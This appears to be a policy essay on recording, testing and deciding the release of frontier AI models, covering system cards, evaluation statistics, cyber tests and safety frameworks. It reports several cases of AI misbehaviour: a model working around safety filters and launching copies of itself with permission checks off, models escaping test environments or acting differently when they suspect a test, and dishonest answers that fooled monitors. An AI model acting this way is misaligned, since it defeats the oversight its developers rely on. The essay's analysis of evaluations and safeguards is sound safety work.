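Tools, instructions and safeguards can change a test result even when the model's weights stay the same. The World Internet Conference report describes frontier capabilities as the product of models, tools and environments together. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where the system prompt contained safety instructions. When Fable 5.2's filters block a request, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude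 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A tester who recorded only "Fable 5.2" could therefore attribute the older model's answers to Fable 5.2.

The entry on uses and users helps ensure that the record covers the people the model actually serves. Employees are easy to overlook because they start using a model before its release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own research, and the company's monitoring found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or starting copies of itself with permission checks switched off. A record that began on release day would omit these cases, which made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

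A threat model keeps testers from measuring the wrong thing, as the Massengill company did when it checked its medicine's flavour. Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers an AI model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. The second covers an AI model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to do the first but not the second, a difference that a single "biology" score would not have shown.

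Fixing the test plan beforehand stops a developer from moving the pass mark after seeing the score. The card has some marks of this kind. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on a test of diagnosing real engineering problems.

The larger conclusions depend more on judgement. Reviewing the November card, thezvi complained that readers couldn't tell what biology or cybersecurity results would have changed Anthropic's mind. That seems fair, because a developer can set criteria in advance even for conclusions that depend on judgement. In September, for example, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic could have announced in advance how many ratings of 4 would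 count as crossing the threshold.

The EU Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in a separate safety framework, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. But the deadline for finalising the framework can be as late as two weeks before release, by which time a developer could have seen most of its test results.

The record should include test methods alongside results, because small changes in a test can reverse a ranking. Anthropic updated its multiple-choice virology test for newer models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but a reader who saw only one pair of scores could easily have concluded that one model was more capable.

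If a record has no entry for known gaps, readers may take a missing result for a good one. Anthropic writes that it skipped a set of automated AI research tests because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It calls its result on political influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. It also doubts that its test of evading DNA screening shows much about whether the resulting designs would work. More recently, Help Net Security reported that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

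Outside reports are a check on the developer's interest in a good result if the reader can see what the outsiders did. The September card reproduces METR's findings along with their limits. METR had access to the model for ten business days, while the EU Code suggests at least 20 for most evaluations. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including an interview with an employee, and also used a source it couldn't disclose. It was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

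The record must also identify the people who accepted the result. Anthropic explains its reasons at length but attributes them to "we", and the card's table of contents has no heading for who approved the release. The EU Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk, and suggests that one executive who monitors risk should have no role in research or products. However, the Model Report only has to describe how the company decided. China's 2024 signature rule was stricter on this point and gave named people a reason to read the report.

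| Entry | EU Model Report | California's transparency report | September 2026 system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and fingerprint | Versions, but no fingerprint | Release date only | Model names; snapshots described in words |
| Tools, instructions and safeguards | Yes, with the system prompt | No separate item | Yes |
| Uses and users | Yes, including work on other models | Intended uses; internal risks go to the state separately | Yes, including internal use |
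| Threat models | Yes | No separate item | Yes |
| Test plan fixed beforehand | Risk tiers in a separate framework; no test plan | Thresholds in a separate framework; no test plan | Marks for some tests |
| Methods and results | Yes, with random examples | Summaries, from large developers only | Yes, with some evidence redacted |
| Known gaps | Uncertainties, assumptions and limits of safeguards | No | Yes |
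| Outside reports | Yes, where available | Extent of outside involvement, from large developers only | Yes, including METR's limits |
| Names and reasons | Reasons, but no names | No | Reasons; no heading for who approved |

### What the public doesn't see

The EU Model Report is for the regulator. Signatories publish a summary only when, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, but the summary must still describe the results and safeguards at a high level.

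California lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The EU's rule on public summaries does not require developers to mark removals, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

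Some of this secrecy is clearly sensible. A list of prompts that got past a model's filters is useful to the next attacker, and test questions lose their value once they end up in training data. Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Summaries of new models in the style of *The Batch* list what companies withhold. For Mythos 5, *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters, architecture, training data and training methods. Under the Code, the AI Office would get at least a high-level description of the architecture, training data and training methods.

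Readers lose most when the missing material supports the main conclusion. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research. The company writes that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI, but it redacted many of those measures from the public version of its August risk report, so the public can't check the conclusion. In an earlier risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it would show redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a decent compromise if the reviewers are free to object to the redactions.

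Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the problem is general. In most machine-learning research, they write, more important claims face a stronger expectation that others can repeat the work, but they find the reverse for claims that a frontier model is safe enough to release. If a developer reports that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, an outsider needs the prompts, the rules for judging answers, the scoring scheme and the model version to check the result. Developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the instructions given to raters. For red-team tests of weapons risks, they almost never publish the procedure or the reasons for the threshold.

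The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosing information about their models. None adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers couldn't rule out that a model had already seen the answers.

The proposal would have NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require an inventory of every such claim in a paper. For each claim, researchers would state which version they tested, in what environment, with which components, and what remains uncertain. They would publish the evidence where they safely could, and a confidential panel would examine the rest. If even the panel couldn't see the evidence, the claim could stay in the paper as background but couldn't support a conclusion that a model was below a threshold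 or fit for release.

The list of typical omissions calls for caution because it is the researchers' own summary, without a count of how many records have each fault. A conference can also set rules only for papers submitted to it, while most release decisions rest on system cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, which is true of some research but much less obviously true of a product launch. Still, any regulator could adopt the principle that a claim should be no stronger than the evidence an independent reviewer has seen. Under this principle, Anthropic's statement about the pace of its research would carry very little weight unless outside reviewers had examined the redacted measures.

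### Model A

The example below shows the opening entries for Model A, a fictional general-purpose model that its developer runs on its own servers, with web search and a tool for writing and running code. Some of the fields come from the EU's separate Model Documentation Form, which covers a model's name, version, release date, uses and software dependencies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rest come from the entries above.

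| Field | Model A |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Model A, version 1.0, release candidate 3 |
| Fingerprint of the weights | Begins 9f2c41 |
| Version for testing full ability | Model A helpful-only, trained without refusals; fingerprint begins 07be5d |
| Access | Hosted; customers never receive the weights |
| Tools | Web search; code execution in an isolated environment without network access |
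| Instructions | System prompt, version 12 |
| Safeguards | Refusal training; filters on inputs and outputs for biology and cybersecurity; account checks |
| Intended uses | Writing, research, software development and office work |
| Users | Adults with an account; businesses that build it into their own products |
| Use inside the developer | Engineers have used it since October 5, 2026, including to write training code for its successor |
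| Planned release | January 18, 2027 |

The helpful-only version has its own fingerprint because it is a different set of weights. If testers use it to test Model A's knowledge of pathogens, that has to be in the record, and the developer has to explain why the result applies to release candidate 3. The system prompt has a version number because the developer can rewrite it in an afternoon without changing the weights. The entry on internal use shows that some of the risk began more than three months before the planned release.

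The developer needs to write down the threat models and the test plan before anyone runs a test. It can add the results and the names later.

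## Running the tests and stating what the results show

Model A's developer should start its test plan from the claims it hopes to make, because different claims need different tests. To claim that Model A handles nine in ten risky requests properly, the developer needs a large set of requests and a way to grade the answers. To claim that Model A would be of little use to an amateur trying to make a pathogen, it needs to watch amateurs attempt the task. Testers mostly rely on automated task sets, red-teaming by experts, trials that compare people with and without the model, and attacks on the safeguards.

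### Automated task sets

In an automated test, software gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its responses. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a sensible order of work. Testers first write down which ability they want to measure and what they are leaving out. They then choose the items and check that the best current models don't already score near the top, since the test could no longer show which of them is better. They try a small batch to catch bugs, then run the full set with several attempts at each item and keep all the inputs and outputs.

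Marking is easy when a program either runs or crashes. For free text, testers often have another language model apply a written marking scheme, and NAAIMES advises them to compare a sample of the model's marks with human marks. It also warns that automation can lead testers to favour what is easy to mark automatically over the ability they care about.

A test result directly shows only what share of the tasks one version of the model completed with particular settings. If the tasks include a step essential to an attack, and the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, a low score is good evidence that the model can't enable an amateur to carry out the attack. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a real attack includes steps that the test left out.

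### Red-teaming by experts

Red-teamers can follow up on an odd answer, whereas an automated test set contains only questions written in advance. They start with a goal from the threat model, such as getting Model A to help plan a break-in at a power company, and have a fixed amount of time with a stated version of the model. They try different approaches and save every conversation. Specialists then judge how much the answers would have helped, because a wrong answer about virology, for example, can convince people who aren't virologists.

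A successful red-team attack proves that a flaw exists, but a week without one shows only that those red-teamers, with the access they had, found nothing in that time. The developer therefore needs to record how many people took part, what they knew, how long they worked and what was off limits.

NIST's evaluation programme ARIA adds field testing, in which people use a system in realistic scenarios. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST hopes human testers will reveal previously unknown effects, both good and bad.

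### Trials with and without the model

To find out what a model adds to what people can already do, testers recruit people who resemble the attackers in the threat model. For an attacker with basic training, they might recruit biology students. They randomly assign the participants to two groups. One can use only the internet, and the other can also use the model. Both groups attempt the same harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and graders score the results without knowing who was in which group. Researchers call the difference between the groups' results "uplift".

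Randomly assigning people to work with or without the model lets testers attribute a difference in success rates to the model, so these trials provide the best evidence about a threat that depends on human users. But they are expensive and often small. Suppose 20 people work with Model A and eight succeed, while 20 work without it and four succeed. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −8 to 48. The developer couldn't honestly report that Model A provides no uplift, or that it doubles the success rate.

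Comparison groups are also getting harder to find. METR redesigned its experiment on software developers' productivity in February 2026 because the spread of AI was affecting which developers and tasks ended up in the study. In May it distinguished uplift on people's old tasks, on their new tasks and in the value of their work, and showed that the three can differ substantially when people with AI switch to different tasks. A trial that times students on a set exercise could miss a student who uses the model to attempt something they would never have tried alone.

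### Attacks on safeguards

To test safeguards, testers use the product as customers would get it and try to get answers that the safeguards should block. They record which safeguard, if any, stopped each attempt, and whether any answer that got through would have been of real use. The developer then fixes the weaknesses, and the testers start again.

The results support a claim about how much effort an attack takes, for instance that attackers of a certain skill needed 40 hours to get a useful answer. A success rate alone is much less informative. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests and get one useful answer each for ten of the requests and none for the rest. They could accurately report either that 1% of attempts succeeded or that the safeguards failed on 10% of requests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research showing that differences between published success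 rates often come more from measurement choices than from the quality of the attacks. They also cite an experiment in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every automatic monitor the researchers tried, which is a good reason to have a specialist check some of the marks by hand.

### A weak attempt produces a reassuring score

A model can have a dangerous ability and still score low on a test for it if the testers don't try hard enough to bring it out. They might write a vague prompt, withhold useful tools, stop the model early or count a refusal as an inability. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. If the developer doesn't report that effort, readers can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks the ability or the testing was too weak to reveal it.

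Repeated attempts at a simulated cyberattack showed that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights anyone can download, could get much further than it did on average. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One of their tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

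That single success changed the finding from "cannot" to "can, but not reliably". If the model's true success rate is 10%, a single attempt would have had a 90% chance of failing, and ten attempts would have had a 35% chance of all failing (0.9¹⁰). The institutes also allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. With a much smaller limit, they might well have reported that the model was harmless.

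The institutes' other test measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading US models. It never reached the most serious level, full control of the target, which the US models reached on 20 of the 41. To measure the US models' full ability, the testers switched off the safeguards used in their public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block the attacks. A buyer comparing the finished products would therefore need a separate test with all safeguards switched on.

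If testers keep adjusting a prompt until the model does well on a particular set of questions, the prompt may suit only those questions. NAAIMES recommends splitting the items into three sets that don't overlap: perhaps two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. A developer that wanted 1,000 items in Model A's final test would then need about 3,300 to 5,000 in total. NAAIMES adds that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage, so a developer with plenty of items could tune on a smaller share.

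The elicitation entry in Model A's record should list both the settings testers kept and those they tried and dropped, along with the number of attempts and the amount of computation per attempt. NAAIMES also asks testers to name the service that ran the model, because a faulty or cheaper set-up can make the same model perform worse, and a developer might mistake a software bug for a lack of ability.

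### From 900 passes to a percentage

Suppose the testers send release candidate 3 of Model A, with its filters off, 1,000 independent risky requests, and it responds acceptably to 900. The pass rate is 90%, but another 1,000 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

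The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from about 88% to 92%. If the testers repeated the test many times with fresh requests, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against treating scores as absolute measures.

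A developer also needs to decide what the percentage refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that developers often confuse. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The interval of 88% to 92% is for generalized accuracy, which is what a regulator usually cares about, since real users won't ask only the test questions.

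For the exact questions in the test, the only uncertainty comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains that the simple formula therefore gives too wide an interval. One model may be clearly better than another on the test itself but not on similar questions. For example, if a rival to Model A passed 915 of a different 1,000 requests, the difference of 1.5 points would have a margin of about 2.5 points either way.

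Keller and colleagues tried a more elaborate method, a generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. It estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, and it often gives narrower intervals. However, it relies on more assumptions, which testers should disclose.

The same method can separate two kinds of failure that produce the same average. Model A would score 90% if it failed the same 100 of 1,000 requests every time, or if it failed each request one time in ten. In the second case, a user who repeated a forbidden request five times would have a 41% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.9⁵). In the first case, repeating any of the other 900 requests would never produce one. NIST found a difference of this sort between two sets of reasoning problems. The models averaged roughly 83% on both, but their answers to a given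 question were more consistent on word problems about tables than on logic problems.

Testers can see this only if they run each item several times. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also argues that accuracy alone is not enough, drawing on more than 500 runs with 14 models.

Small improvements need especially careful checking. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

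### What 1,000 clean attempts show

Suppose the testers switch Model A's safeguards on, make 1,000 independent attempts to get forbidden help with biology, and never succeed. The safeguards' true failure rate may still be above zero. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that none of n attempts succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, this bound is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

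For 1,000 clean attempts, the bound is 0.3%, which is the highest failure rate that the test leaves reasonably plausible. Model A's actual rate may be far lower. If the failure rate is p, the probability of at least one failure in k further attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 0.3%, the probability of at least one failure in the next 1,000 attempts is about 95%, even though the first 1,000 were clean.

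| Independent attempts, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The last column matters because a popular service may handle millions of requests a day. If one failure could help someone start an epidemic, even 10,000 attempts without a failure offer little reassurance. A developer can rarely run enough attempts to rely on the count alone to show that a system is safe, and needs some other reason to think that failures are rare or that a single one wouldn't be enough to cause the harm.

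The rule also works for dangerous abilities if we count successes instead of failures. Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be about 7%, but they probably weren't, since all 41 vulnerabilities were in the same piece of software.

### What breaks the calculation

These formulas assume that the items are independent. Testers often write 100 scenarios and then reword each one ten times. If the ten versions always succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent items, and the upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.3% to 3%. The interval around 90% widens to between 84% and 96%. Running one prompt many times causes the same problem. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own baseline in the statistical model so that repeated runs don't count as new prompts.

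Leaked questions are worse, because no interval accounts for them. Suppose 200 of Model A's 1,000 requests had appeared in its training data with correct answers, and it passed all 200. It would have passed 700 of the 800 new ones, or 87.5%, which is below the bottom of the original interval. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that keeps its test data away from model developers to prevent this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The questions must also stay secret during the test, because a company running the model on its own servers could keep them. A model can also inflate its score without a leak, for example by looking up the answers online, so NAAIMES advises testers to switch off internet access where the task doesn't need it and to search the transcripts for cheating.

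The rule of three is least reliable against an adaptive attacker. The 0.3% bound applies to attempts like those in the test, but a real attacker learns from each refusal and changes approach. Once somebody finds a wording that works, anyone who copies it may succeed nearly every time. The thousand clean attempts are still worth reporting, as long as the developer doesn't present 0.3% as the chance that a determined attacker will succeed. To estimate that chance, the developer needs results from skilled people trying to break the safeguards, along with the hours and resources they used.

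Models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot, have escaped from their test environments. The developer should therefore record how testers checked for changed behaviour and for escapes, and what they found.

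### Five months to build, solved on first use

AISI published Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far, on December 1, 2026. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route to the target. The model started with a connection to the network but no login details for its Windows systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

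GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, presumably for its fastest run. Either figure could be right, so testers should state whether a time is the median or the fastest.

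Testers who report success in "every completed run" should also state how many runs were completed. Ten successes out of ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and three out of three with one as low as 37%. The testers should also explain why any runs didn't finish.

AISI's list of limitations is a good example of how to record a test's known gaps. The models' safeguards were off. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. All of these conditions make the result a poor guide to how often the models would succeed against a well-defended company.

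Other limitations may have made the results understate the models' ability. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' ability, but not the danger to a particular company, which also depends on the company's defenders. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar distinction. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, while noting that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

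### Running out of tasks

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI ran it. METR has had the same problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures task length by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. Most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model can do nearly all of them, the test can show only that its horizon is long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

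METR responded with longer tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a test set's longest tasks were twice the current horizon, horizons would reach the length of those tasks in less than four months, less time than AISI took to build Zero Energy.

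Harder tasks are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing them.

METR also tested the models on tasks that depend on judgement, where they did much worse. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

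Critics think this gap undermines the time horizon itself. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the time horizon reveals almost nothing about AI's wider effects, partly because METR's original tasks were marked automatically, involved no one else and rarely punished mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the criticism some support. It estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can manage in real research.

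Naam seems right that a 27-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any 27-hour job. But this limit is less reassuring about safety than about office jobs. An attacker can choose a task with a clear result, such as getting into a computer, and try again after each failure. An automatically marked test may therefore be a fairly good guide to a model's ability to carry out such break-ins, while a research manager would learn more from OpenAI's internal figures. For each threat model, Model A's developer should explain whether the real task resembles the tested one. If the model scored near the top of a test, the developer should report that result as showing only a minimum level of ability.

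## Deciding on release, and when the decision must be reopened

Before a developer releases a model, somebody has to explain why the test results mean that it is safe enough, because scores alone don't settle the decision. For a danger such as biological weapons, the two main explanations are that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm, and that it is capable enough but its safeguards will stop people from using that ability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call these inability and control arguments. They also describe an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, which matters most when the worry is the model's own conduct.

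### Arguing that the model can't do it

An inability argument requires that the model score low on an essential step of the attack, after thorough elicitation and with a margin for later improvements. The developer then doesn't have to prove anything about its filters or its security, because even someone who stole the weights would have a model that couldn't carry out the attack.

The argument fails if the testers underestimate the model. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

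The argument also gets weaker as models improve. Explaining that February's rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

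Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that ruling out that the model had reached it took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

### Arguing that the safeguards will hold

A control argument needs the results of attacks on the finished product. The developer also has to show how quickly it would notice a successful attack and fix the weakness it exploited, and why nobody could get hold of the model without its safeguards.

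The argument fails if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past the model's refusals and filters. It also fails if a thief copies the weights, if an employee misuses an unfiltered internal version, or if the developer loosens a filter because customers complained about it.

A developer can argue for release without claiming that no harmful answer will ever get through. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), biosecurity specialists advised the company that a model would contribute to a weapon mostly through repeated help over a long period. Anthropic therefore designed its filters mainly against universal jailbreaks and did not try to block every isolated fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin. That seems a sensible use of effort, but the argument depends heavily on the specialists being right about how people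 would use the model.

### When Anthropic couldn't rule out a threshold

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. A model needed level 3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below that threshold to need only level 2. But it had shown some improvement on related tasks, so Anthropic decided to prepare level 3 safeguards for its next most advanced model without waiting for proof that the model needed them.

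That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of these tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic still couldn't determine whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It released the model under level 3 as a precaution and kept the option of returning to level 2 if further testing showed level 3 was unnecessary.

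Under level 3, separate AI models read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic also ran slower monitoring afterwards and paid outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks. To protect the weights, it limited how quickly data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. In the same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It reasoned that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model.

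Anthropic was right to treat doubt as a reason for stronger safeguards. It could do so because it had built them in advance. A developer that starts building them after the test results arrive will be under much more pressure to conclude that its model is harmless.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company had committed in 2023 to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, and hadn't publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Both statements are true, and they show the problem with a voluntary policy, which is that a company can change the terms it has to comply with.

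### Thresholds and promises to stop

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. Companies set these thresholds in published safety policies, often called frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, which the company explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

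OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. It said that this evidence and an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had made the company's work on monitoring and containment more urgent at every stage of training. Waiting until the release decision to address these risks would have been too late.

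Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels below some of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, explains that when a model reaches a tracked level, this prompts an assessment and proportionate safeguards before the model reaches the critical level.

Anthropic made its commitments more conditional when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new policy no longer lists the protections that future models will need. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which is mostly to make "a strong argument" that a particular catastrophe won't happen. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

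In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two cases, both involving models that can replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it is well ahead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise covers a model that has crossed only a biological threshold, as Anthropic believes Mythos 5.1 has. For those models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its level 3 protections. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

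Even the research threshold has proved hard to define. Anthropic revised it in July to make clear that a steady overall pace of AI progress wouldn't meet it, even if progress would have slowed a lot without AI tools.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the thresholds were ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to deliver the strongest safeguards. A RAND report had described security against the most capable attackers' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". Anthropic adds in the policy that if careful companies pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

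In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, while accepting that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version described the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy as a massive change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse.

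GovAI's preference is reasonable. The remaining promises are still weak because, as Anthropic admits, it will often lack the information to tell whether their conditions apply.

### How the frameworks scored

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

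Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI assessed the same twelve companies that month and asked how firm their commitments were. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned lower scores than "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others checked it. The overall score gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

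| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating | Analysing | Identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
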